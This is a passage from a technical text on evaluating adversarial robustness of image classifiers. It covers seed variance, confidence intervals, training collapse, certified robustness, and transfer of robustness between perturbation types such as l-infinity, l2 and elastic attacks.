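At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 5 for 100. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a network that scores 50% on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images should score roughly 49% to 51% on new images of the same kind.

LIET's three runs had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, well below 0.5. The spread can be this small because every network was tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one network tends to be hard for the others. The spread therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty from the test set, and training more networks does not reduce that uncertainty.

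Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison between them more precise. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 images, and one is right on 525 of these and the other on the remaining 475. The difference is 0.5 points. Its standard error is about √1,000/10,000, or 0.32 points, because only the images on which the networks disagree contribute to it. Treating the two scores as coming from separate test sets would give a standard error of 0.71 points.

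### Standard deviation, standard error and t-interval

For n runs with scores s₁ to sₙ and mean s̄, the usual formulas are

$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \bar{s} \pm t_{n-1}\,\mathrm{SE}$$

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much networks differ from one another. More runs make the estimate of it more accurate but do not make it smaller on average. The standard error (SE) measures how precisely the runs determine the method's average, and it shrinks as runs are added. The t-interval gives a range for that average, extending t standard errors on either side of the observed mean. The value of t comes from a standard table and is large when there are few runs, because they give only a rough estimate of the SD.

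Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) list the score of every run in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*. They trained a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Five runs of their method had accuracies of 22.42%, 22.23%, 22.27%, 22.12% and 22.52% under 20-step PGD.

The mean of the five runs is 22.31% and the standard deviation is 0.16 points. The reported standard deviation is 0.15, perhaps because of rounding. Dividing 0.16 by √5 gives a standard error of 0.07 points. The critical t value for five runs is 2.78, so the 95% confidence interval for the method's average is 22.12% to 22.51%.

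Someone who plans to train one network has a different question, namely what score that network will get. The interval for a single new run is wider:

$$\bar{s} \pm t_{n-1}\,\mathrm{SD}\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

Here it spans 21.83% to 22.79%. Both intervals assume the runs are independent and their scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is reasonable when all the networks train successfully but not when some runs collapse.

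The number after a "±" can be a standard deviation, a standard error or the half-width of a t-based confidence interval. For LIET's three runs, these are 0.15, 0.09 and 0.37 points. Pan and Yao state that they report standard deviations, but a reader who mistook 49.99 ± 0.15 for a confidence interval would think the average more than twice as precise as it is.

The next table shows how extra runs improve precision. The third column gives the half-width of the 95% interval as a multiple of the standard deviation. The last column gives the 95% range for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the measured one.

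| Runs | t | Half-width of interval | Range for true SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the confidence interval, which justifies training two more networks. Three runs also give little information about stability, since a measured standard deviation of 0.15 points is compatible with a true one of almost a full point.

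### Differences inside and outside the noise

To compare two methods, the tester needs an interval for the difference between their averages:

$$(\bar{s}_1-\bar{s}_2) \pm t\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SD}_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{\mathrm{SD}_2^2}{n_2}}$$

In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, LIET has an accuracy of 49.99 ± 0.15 under AutoAttack, and FGSM-PGI has 49.89 ± 0.08. The difference is 0.10 points with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.41, so the data do not show which method is better.

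PGD-AT-WA scores 50.49 ± 0.15. It leads LIET by 0.50 points, with a standard error of 0.12 and an interval of 0.16 to 0.84. Variation between seeds can't easily explain this difference. But half a point is only 50 test images, so the result is most reliable for this test set and training recipe.

The 21 methods in the benchmark form 210 pairs. If all the methods were equally robust, the 95% interval for the difference would still exclude zero in about ten of those pairs. A reader can use the ordinary interval for a comparison chosen in advance, but needs a wider one for the largest gap found by searching the table.

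If the true difference in robustness between LIET and FGSM-PGI is 0.10 points and the standard deviations are as measured, a tester needs roughly two dozen runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a lot of training for an answer that would benefit few users, so it would be more sensible to call the methods equally robust and choose between them by memory or training time.

Even a large lead can be due to chance when each method is run only once. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two ways of making openly released models harder to adapt to harmful uses. With the first seed, one method led by 12 points in one test and 25 in another, but it did worse than the other method with both of the other seeds.

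### An average that describes no network

A mean can be misleading, as it is for ELLE, a single-step method from 2024 that encourages the loss to stay locally linear. Its accuracy under AutoAttack in the benchmark is 32.46 ± 25.27% on CIFAR-10, over three runs. The t-interval extends from −30% to 95%, which covers almost every possible accuracy as well as impossible negative values.

The mean and standard deviation are enough to reconstruct the likely scores. Suppose that two runs had the same accuracy and the third was lower by d. The mean is then d/3 below the two equal runs, and the standard deviation is d/√3. Solving for the scores gives

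$$s_{\text{two runs}} = \bar{s}+\frac{\mathrm{SD}}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad s_{\text{third run}} = \bar{s}-\frac{2\,\mathrm{SD}}{\sqrt{3}}$$

Applying this to each attack gives the following scores, in per cent:

| Attack | Reported mean ± SD | Two runs, reconstructed | Third run, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 52.7 | 46.7 |
| PGD-20 | 48.89 ± 5.98 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
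| CR Attack | 39.77 ± 12.77 | 47.1 | 25.0 |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 47.0 | 3.3 |

On this reading, two networks had ordinary robustness and one had almost none. The mean of 32.46% is more than 14 points from all three. The gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack is 5.7 points for the first two networks and 43.5 for the third, so the average gap of 18.3 points is also far from the gap for any of them.

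These scores are reconstructed, so the tester should check them against the individual run results that Pan and Yao released. Pan and Yao do not say whether they divided by n − 1 or by n in the standard deviation, but n − 1 is more likely because dividing by n would put the third run below zero. The assumption that two runs were exactly equal matters less, because if no ELLE run exceeded 50.49%, the highest mean under AutoAttack in the table, the lowest run must lie between 3.3% and 3.6%.

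The results for the two healthy networks also look plausible. Their accuracy falls by only half a point from PGD-10 to PGD-50 and is nearly the same under CR Attack and AutoAttack, as it is for most methods in the table. On the third network, CR Attack would leave accuracy 22 points higher than AutoAttack does. That gap is consistent with using an attack that has no gradient-free component on a network with misleading gradients.

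Under PGD-10, the third network is only six points less accurate than the others. The benchmark selects checkpoints by their PGD-10 accuracy, which would explain how one with 3% accuracy under AutoAttack was chosen as the final network.

FGSM-RS, the random-start method, also has a large spread, at 43.09 ± 5.33 under AutoAttack. The same reconstruction gives two runs at 46.2% and one at 36.9%. The lower run would have 43.3% under PGD-10. Both of its scores are within half a point of the benchmark's results for plain FGSM training, so this run too may have collapsed early and been scored at a checkpoint from before the collapse. A low score after checkpoint selection can be a sign of a collapse that the table does not otherwise show.

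A method's spread on one dataset is also a poor guide to its spread on another. These are standard deviations under AutoAttack, in points:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 25.27 | 2.37 | 0.21 |
| FGSM-RS | 5.33 | 2.24 | 0.67 |
| ZeroGrad | 2.19 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| FGSM-AT | 0.30 | 0.54 | 3.77 |
| NuAT | 0.18 | 3.29 | 0.44 |
| PGD-AT-WA | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

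FGSM-AT becomes less stable as the benchmark gets harder, which Pan and Yao describe as the general tendency, but ELLE and FGSM-RS become more stable, and ZeroGrad and NuAT show no steady trend. With three runs, much of this pattern may depend on whether a rare collapse occurred. PGD-AT-WA is the only one of the six methods with a small spread on all three datasets.

### Collapse as a yes-or-no event

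If a method sometimes collapses, a tester should report the collapse rate separately from the robustness of the networks that did not collapse. If each run collapses independently with probability q, the probability that none of n runs collapses is (1 − q)ⁿ.

If one run in ten collapses, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that three runs will include no collapse. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or 59 runs if the rate is one in twenty.

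After n runs without a collapse, the 95% upper limit on the rate is the value at which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

$$q_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For three runs, this is 63%. A method that collapses more often than not could pass a three-seed test without a single failure.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a collapse if the rate is 10% | Upper limit on the rate after no collapses |
|---|---|---|
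| 3 | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 14% |
| 29 | 95% | 10% |

The estimate is also imprecise when a run does collapse. If one of ELLE's three runs collapsed, an exact 95% confidence interval for its collapse rate would run from about 1% to 91%. The benchmark would show that ELLE can collapse on CIFAR-10, but not how often.

Comparing collapse rates takes even more runs. In Pan's weight-drift experiments, two of four runs collapsed without the guard and none of four collapsed with it. If the guard made no difference and two of the eight runs were going to collapse anyway, both would be in the unguarded group 21% of the time by chance, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the guard prevents collapse.

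The number of collapsed runs depends on how collapse is defined, so the tester should fix the definition before looking at the scores. One workable rule is to count a run as collapsed if its AutoAttack accuracy is less than half the median of all runs. This rule fails if most runs collapse, so it also needs a minimum accuracy. The tester should apply it to the last checkpoint, because selecting the best one can hide a collapse.

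### Certified robustness across ten seeds

All the scores so far come from attacks and are upper bounds on robustness. A verifier gives a lower bound by trying to prove, for each input, that no permitted change alters the network's answer. The share of inputs for which it succeeds is the network's certified robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how this share varies between seeds.

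They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST, identical except for the seed, and stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on the first 100 test images, with up to five minutes for each attempted proof. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.057 points. Certified robustness varied far more:

| Perturbation budget | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation |
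|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |

The networks with the highest and lowest certified robustness differed by as much as 83 points. A repeat of the experiment used photographs of the surface of Mars, in which the network had to detect frost. On these photographs, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for clean accuracy and between 4.9 and 11.8 points for certified robustness.

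Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed to improve certified robustness. None reported a confidence interval, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing without a measure of uncertainty.

The experiment makes a strong case for training several networks, but several of its features limit what we can conclude from the 28.9 points. Its networks had ordinary training, with no adversarial examples and no attempt to make proofs easier. Such training doesn't control how close the decision boundary comes to an image, so two networks with equal accuracy can easily differ in robustness. The papers in the survey trained networks specifically for certified robustness and may have had much smaller spreads.

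The stopping rule also makes the contrast look larger, because ending every run as soon as it reaches the same test accuracy pushes the accuracies together. Without this rule, clean accuracy might have varied more, which would have made the ratio of several hundred between the two standard deviations smaller.

The spread also depends on the budget tested. Mean certified robustness falls by 59 points between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. At that slope, a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the budget the networks can withstand, or roughly 14% of 0.007. This rough calculation suggests that moderate differences between networks produced an extreme spread because they were tested where the curve is steepest. Reporting the largest budget at which each network keeps, say, half its certificates would give a steadier comparison.

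The sample of 100 inputs has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too small to explain the spread on MNIST. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six budgets, so the choice of inputs could account for much of the spread.

A further test by Le and Cao supports this interpretation. They split the inputs into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so the differences between networks were real. On the Mars images it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, but with ten networks a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79, so that estimate is very uncertain.

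A verifier can also fail to find a proof that exists, particularly under a time limit. Some of the variation may therefore come from how easy each network is to verify. Running AutoAttack on the same ten networks would help separate this from differences in robustness.

The five runs of Cho and colleagues differ from this experiment in nearly every respect. They used multi-step adversarial training and scored the networks with an attack on the full test set, and the standard deviation was about 0.16 points. The benchmark shows nearly the same spread for PGD-AT-WA, at 0.15 to 0.17 points. Multi-step training seems to produce consistent robust accuracy, at least with these small ResNets at the usual budget.

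One seed is still not enough to compare methods. Cho and colleagues use their first run, which scored 22.42%, in the main comparison. The best competing method scored 21.85%, lower than all five of their runs. But they repeated only their own method, so we don't know how much the competing method's score would vary between seeds.

### Cost and small networks

How many networks to train depends on the claim. Five is a reasonable minimum for estimating a method's average performance if the method has no history of collapse. Detecting differences of a few tenths of a point can take ten or more, and showing that collapse is rare takes about thirty.

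At the benchmark's training times, 29 runs on CIFAR-10 would take 21 hours with LIET and 57 hours with PGD-AT-WA. On Tiny-ImageNet, they would take nearly four days with LIET and nearly ten with PGD-AT-WA. A single-step method's speed therefore also reduces the time needed to test it properly, and a developer can use some of the time saved on each run to train with more seeds.

Testing can take more computing time than training. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours to run AutoAttack on one large CIFAR-10 network with a single graphics processor. But 1,000 of the 10,000 images are enough to count collapses, because the standard error is then at most 1.6 points, small enough to distinguish 47% from 3%. AutoAttack also runs faster on weak networks, because it stops attacking an image once one of its component attacks succeeds.

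PGD-10 alone would be a risky substitute. If the ELLE reconstruction is right, a failed network would have looked only slightly worse than the others under PGD-10. A short attack with a different loss, or a brief run of Square Attack, is a better way to screen for failed networks.

A tester can also save compute by using small networks, since training dozens of them takes as much compute as training one large one. Small networks are useful for discovering that a method can collapse, but much less useful for showing that it will not, because the spread may change with the network and the data.

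In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found little variation between seeds in their MNIST networks and therefore used one seed for each CIFAR-10 network. Assuming that low variation on one dataset carries over to another is risky. It may be acceptable for what they measured, which was distances to the decision boundary and its curvature. It is less safe for robust accuracy after single-step training, where NuAT's standard deviation rose from 0.18 to 3.29 points when only the dataset changed, from CIFAR-10 to the similar CIFAR-100.

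A sensible plan is to train about thirty small networks to look for collapses, then at least five full-size networks to measure robust accuracy. If none of the small networks collapse, the 10% upper limit on the collapse rate applies only to the small networks.

### When one network is enough

One training run is enough when the aim is to measure how robust a particular network is, for example to decide whether to deploy it. The scores of other networks trained the same way are irrelevant, since nobody will use those networks. RobustBench likewise scores individual networks that researchers submit. The remaining uncertainty comes from the attack and the test images. The result applies only to the network tested, so a score of 50% does not show that its training method usually gives 50%.

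Le and Cao object to training many networks and deploying the most robust one, even when the claim concerns only one specific network. They argue that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after seeing the results, and that large gains from changing a seed give little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem. They add that a lucky network may not keep its advantage on new inputs.

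The objection about learned structure is the weakest of these. If a verifier has proved that no permitted change to an image affects the network's answer, the proof holds however the network acquired that property. The concern about new inputs is more serious. The correlation between results on the two halves of the Mars images is 0.31, so a network chosen for its results on one half would keep, on average, only about a third of its advantage on the other.

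Reporting only the best run also inflates the score. If results are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, choosing the best of three adds about 0.13 points, more than the difference between LIET and FGSM-PGI.

A developer can rank the networks on held-out training images, pick one and run AutoAttack on it once with the test set. The score is a fair estimate for that network because the test images weren't used to choose it. Any claim about the training method should still use all the runs.

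### A reporting template

Before training, the tester should write down the seeds, the number of runs, both attacks, the checkpoint rule and the definition of collapse. The report should list every run, as in this invented example of a single-step method tested at the last checkpoint. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps are in percentage points.

| Seed | Clean | FGSM | AutoAttack | Gap | Collapsed |
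|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1 | 53.8 | 47.6 | 6.2 | no |
| 1 | 78.6 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 5.6 | no |
| 2 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 0.4 | 87.8 | yes |
| 3 | 79.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 6.4 | no |
| 4 | 78.8 | 53.6 | 47.2 | 6.4 | no |

The summary below the table should contain:

- **Collapses:** one of five runs, with a 95% interval for the rate of 0.5% to 72%.
- **Mean over all runs:** 38.2% under AutoAttack, with a note that no network scored near it.
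- **Mean over the four healthy runs:** 47.6% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and a 95% interval of 47.1% to 48.1%.
- **Gap between the attacks:** 6.2 points on average for the healthy runs, with a 95% interval of 5.5 to 6.8. The tester must calculate the gap for each network first.
- **Test set:** 10,000 images, which adds a standard error of about 0.5 points for new images.
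- **Selection:** none. The report includes every seed the tester started, and gives the reason for any run that did not finish.

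## Testing against kinds of attack absent from training

PGD searches more thoroughly than FGSM, but both attacks search the same l-infinity ball. An attacker might instead change a few pixels by a large amount, bend the image slightly or cover it with artificial snow. Such changes lie outside the ball, so even a perfect search inside it would miss them. To test whether robustness extends to them, a tester has to alter the set of permitted changes as well as the search.

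### Why robustness in one set does not carry over

Two common alternatives to the l-infinity limit also restrict changes to pixel values. An l2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An l1 limit caps the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If an attacker moves every value by the usual 8/255, the l2 length of the change is

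$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

An l2 attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, one of those in use, can leave the l-infinity ball a network was trained on, even though that ball contains changes more than three times as long. This is because the l2 attacker can concentrate the change in a few places. Spread evenly over 16 values, a change of length 0.5 moves each one by 32 levels, four times the l-infinity limit of 8. It fits inside the l-infinity ball only if it is spread over at least 255 values. An l1 budget of 12 is more extreme still, since it allows an attacker to turn four black pixels white.

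Neither set contains the other, so a network can resist every change in one set but fail on some in the other. The earlier linear classifier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a margin of 0.30, is provably robust to l-infinity changes of up to 0.08. Changing only the first input by 0.16 can lower the margin by 0.32, which flips the label. This change totals 0.16, less than the 0.24 total when FGSM changes each of the three inputs by 0.08.

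An attack of size ε can reduce a linear model's margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights if size is measured in the l-infinity norm, but by at most ε times the largest absolute weight if it is measured in the l1 norm. Training against l-infinity attacks therefore favours models that rely on a few strong inputs, while training against l1 attacks favours models that spread their weight over many.

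A limit on how much each pixel may change doesn't suit other kinds of changes. An elastic deformation moves parts of the image by small distances, which a viewer may barely notice even though many pixel values change a lot.

### Building the matrix

To test for transfer between kinds of attack, a tester trains one group of networks against each kind and then runs every attack on every group. The results form a matrix with training attacks as rows and test attacks as columns. Each test attack needs several budgets. This invented example has two:

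| Trained on | Clean | l-infinity, small | l-infinity, large | l2, small | l2, large | Elastic, small | Elastic, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 5 |
| l-infinity | 84 | 75 | 48 | 72 | 25 | 66 | 12 |
| l2 | 86 | 70 | 35 | 76 | 45 | 67 | 14 |
| Elastic | 85 | 22 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 78 | 50 |

The l-infinity network has 66% accuracy under small elastic deformations, which looks like good transfer until one sees that a network with no adversarial training has 60%. The network trained directly on elastic deformations has 78%, roughly the best one could hope for. If a is the accuracy in a cell, a₀ that of the undefended network and a₁ that of the directly trained one, the tester can express transfer as

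$$T = \frac{a-a_0}{a_1-a_0}$$

Transfer (T) from l-infinity training to elastic attacks is 6/18, or 33%, at the small budget and 7/45, or 16%, at the large one. A negative value means that training made the network less accurate under the attack than having no defense. The network trained on elastic attacks has 22% accuracy under the small l-infinity attack, compared with 30% for the undefended network and 75% for the one trained directly on that attack, so T is −18%. At the large budget, the undefended network already has zero accuracy, so training cannot lower it further.

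Each cell should contain the mean and spread over several seeds. Each column needs an attack that works well for its own perturbation set, because a weak attack in an unfamiliar norm would look just like successful transfer. PGD adapts easily to l2, where each step follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length. Under an l1 limit, the equivalent step changes only the one value with the largest gradient, which makes the attack very slow. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, solved this with an attack that updates all the values whose gradients exceed a chosen percentile.

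### Making budgets comparable

A change of up to 8 pixel levels and an elastic shift of 4 pixels have no common unit. Pixel distance is a poor way to compare their strength, as Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) show in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. They adjusted seven kinds of change until each lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by about 10 points. At those settings, the mean squared difference between clean and altered images was 0.02 for an adversarial l-infinity change, 11.79 for random noise and 602.61 for a wave-like distortion.

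Gulshad and Smeulders propose this equal loss of accuracy as the standard. It works for comparing random changes, but an undefended network is so fragile that a tiny adversarial change is enough to cause the loss. A mean squared difference of 0.02 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.14 pixel levels, far below the usual budget of 8. An attack calibrated this way would barely test an adversarially trained network.

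Calibrating on directly trained networks avoids the problem. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained networks against each attack at budgets that doubled from one to the next. The smallest budget should leave a directly trained network about as accurate as an ordinary one is on clean images. The largest should greatly reduce its accuracy or alter the images enough to confuse people. Between these limits, they chose six budgets per attack whose accuracies came as close as possible to those for l-infinity. These are the two ends of the range for five of their ten attacks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

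| Attack | Smallest budget | Accuracy after direct training | Largest budget | Accuracy after direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1 | 84.6% | 32 | 12.9% |
| l2 | 150 | 85.0% | 4,800 | 19.9% |
| l1 | 9,562.5 | 84.4% | 612,000 | 36.1% |
| Elastic | 0.25 | 85.9% | 16 | 22.5% |
| Fog | 128 | 85.8% | 8,192 | 64.7% |

The pixel budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale. The match is good for small budgets but not for large ones, where fog remained much easier to learn than the other attacks.

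The same method gives a fairer l2 match for the l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10. Training directly against each attack gave 71.3% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8, 79.6% at an l2 budget of 160 and 67.3% at an l2 budget of 320. (These attacks aimed at a random wrong class, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that accept any error.) An equally difficult l2 budget therefore lies between 160 and 320, or 0.63 and 1.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Using the l2 distance to a corner of the l-infinity ball, 1.74, would make the l2 attack too strong.

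Kang and colleagues then summarise a network M's robustness to an attack A over its n budgets as

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M) = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

ATA is the best accuracy that direct training achieved at each budget. For elastic deformation, the six ATA values add up to 402.3. A network with accuracies of 80, 70, 50, 30, 10 and 0% would total 240 and score about 60 (100 × 240/402.3). The score is useful for comparing defences, but it does not subtract an undefended network's accuracy, so the tester should report that network's score too.

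The ATA values are public, so anyone with a new defence can calculate this score without training the reference networks. On ImageNet-100, one evaluation took about an hour on a V100 GPU, while adversarially training one network took at least 192 GPU-hours.

Testing at a single budget can reverse the conclusion. If one network has accuracies of 80%, 40% and 5% as the budget grows, and another has 65%, 50% and 25%, the first looks better at the smallest budget and worse at the other two. In an earlier study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) demonstrated a similar problem by deliberately leaving some budgets out of their results. With the small budgets omitted for l1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large ones omitted for l-infinity and l2, training against other attacks seemed to give almost no protection from elastic deformation.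 The full results showed that this training did protect against weak deformations.

### What the first large matrix found

That earlier study was one of the first to fill in such a matrix on full-sized images. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 against five kinds of attack: l-infinity, l2, l1, elastic deformation and JPEG, which alters the image in the transformed space that JPEG compression uses. They set six or seven budgets for each kind, for a total of 32 attacks. They used 10 attack steps in training, or 30 for elastic deformation, and 50 or 100 in testing.

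Elastic training transferred poorly to other kinds of attack. The networks trained this way were more accurate under elastic attacks than under any other kind. Training at elastic budgets of 4 or more generally improved accuracy under strong elastic attacks but reduced it under all the other attacks. Poor calibration can't explain this result, because accuracy fell at every budget of the other attacks.

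Training against l2 attacks transferred better than training against l-infinity attacks. When Kang and colleagues paired l2 budgets from 300 to 4,800 with l-infinity budgets from 1 to 16, the networks trained against l2 attacks were slightly less accurate under l-infinity attacks and more accurate under every other attack. They concluded that l2 may be the better choice for training.

In their follow-up, Kang and colleagues expanded the matrix to 87 adversarially trained networks and 87 attacks, adding fog, snow, patterned Gabor noise and more JPEG attacks. No network scored well against fog unless it had trained on fog. Scores under the l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks were highly correlated, so testing in all three adds less information than it seems to. Kang and colleagues recommend l1, l2-JPEG, elastic and fog attacks as a more varied starting set.

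Kang and colleagues weren't confident that PGD found the worst case for elastic, fog, Gabor and snow attacks. They also cite an l-infinity-trained network that seemed robust to l2 attacks but was much less robust when PGD ran for a million steps. Some of the transfer in the matrix may therefore not be real. The failures to transfer are more reliable because the attacks did find errors.

### When two kinds of robustness conflict

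Training on several kinds of attack at once cannot always fix poor transfer. Tramèr and Boneh proved this using a simple classification problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

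Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 or −300, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses the sign of this sum is right 99.9% of the time. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the sum by only 2, which hardly matters, but an l-infinity attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 shifts the sum by 600 and reverses the answer. A classifier that uses only x₀ withstands the l-infinity attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot alter the sign of x₀, but it fails against the l1 attack, which can turn +1 into −1.

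No combination of the features escapes the conflict. The l-infinity attacker can take an example with label +1 and give its weak features the distribution they have for label −1, leaving x₀ alone. The l1 attacker can take an example with label −1 and reverse x₀, leaving the weak features alone. The two altered examples then have exactly the same distribution but different correct labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least

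$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\infty}(f)+R_{1}(f)\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every classifier f, where R is the error rate under each attack. Always answering +1 does just as well. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations, and prove a slightly weaker result for l-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

Real images need not behave like this, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, so they also measured the cost on CIFAR-10. They used budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity and 2,000/255, or about 7.8, for l1, and trained on both attacks in two ways. The "avg" strategy trains on the examples from every attack, and the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under both attacks:

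| Trained on | Accuracy under l-infinity | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| l1 | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | – | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | – | 61.1% |

Direct training gave 71.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and 66.2% under l1 attacks. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could in principle reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best network fell 5.1 points short, so the conflict is much milder on real images than in the theorem. Joint training was also far better than transfer from l-infinity training. The l1-trained network kept most of its robustness under l-infinity attacks, but the reverse was not true.

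Results were worse on MNIST. Networks trained on l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together seemed to resist gradient attacks, but the "max" network had only about 50% accuracy once gradient-free attacks were included. Tramèr and Boneh found that the networks had learned threshold filters, as Mądry and colleagues had suspected. An l1 or l2 attack can push a pixel over the threshold, but PGD misses this because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Tests against norms absent from training therefore need a gradient-free attack as well.

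Joint training can also make results less stable. When Kang and colleagues trained on l-infinity and elastic attacks together, one seed gave 35% validation accuracy under l-infinity and 74% under elastic, while another gave 47% and 44%. Training on each attack separately gave 74% and 76%, respectively. All the jointly trained networks had about 90% accuracy on their training images, so they had overfitted. The problem arose mainly at large budgets. At small budgets, joint training did nearly as well as training on each attack alone.

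Union accuracy, even when high, does not measure robustness to attackers who combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh tested such an attack by splitting the budget between a rotation or shift and an l-infinity change. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on both kinds had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them.

### Results since 2019

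In a 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a benchmark from nineteen attacks without a pixel-based limit. Eight form the main test. The others include attacks that developers can use for tuning, so that the eight remain unseen. A study with human participants checked that the main distortion level left the images recognisable. These are some of the results on ImageNet, as accuracies in per cent:

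| Network and training | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | JPEG | Elastic | Snow | Kaleidoscope | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, clean images | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, l2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 0.3 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, l-infinity | 76.1 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 30.2 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
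| ConvNeXt-V2-large, clean images | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 4.0 | 16.1 | 19.2 |

The kaleidoscope attack overlays coloured polygons on the image. The last network was trained on a larger collection of images, but without adversarial training. It had no l-infinity robustness, yet it resisted unseen attacks almost as well as the adversarially trained ConvNeXt. DINOv2, another large network without adversarial training, averaged 27.7%, the highest of these results. A network's l-infinity accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its robustness to unseen attacks when the networks being compared also differ in architecture and training data.

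Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as a stronger baseline than l-infinity, but on ResNet-50 its advantage comes from the JPEG attack alone. Over the other seven attacks, the l-infinity network averages 10.4% and the l2 network 10.2%.

Newer work on several norms is mostly about how to train on all of them with less computation. According to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), developers now commonly fine-tune an existing network instead of training from scratch. One method picks an attack type at random, while another more often picks the types on which the network is currently weakest. Training still takes substantial computation when there are many types.

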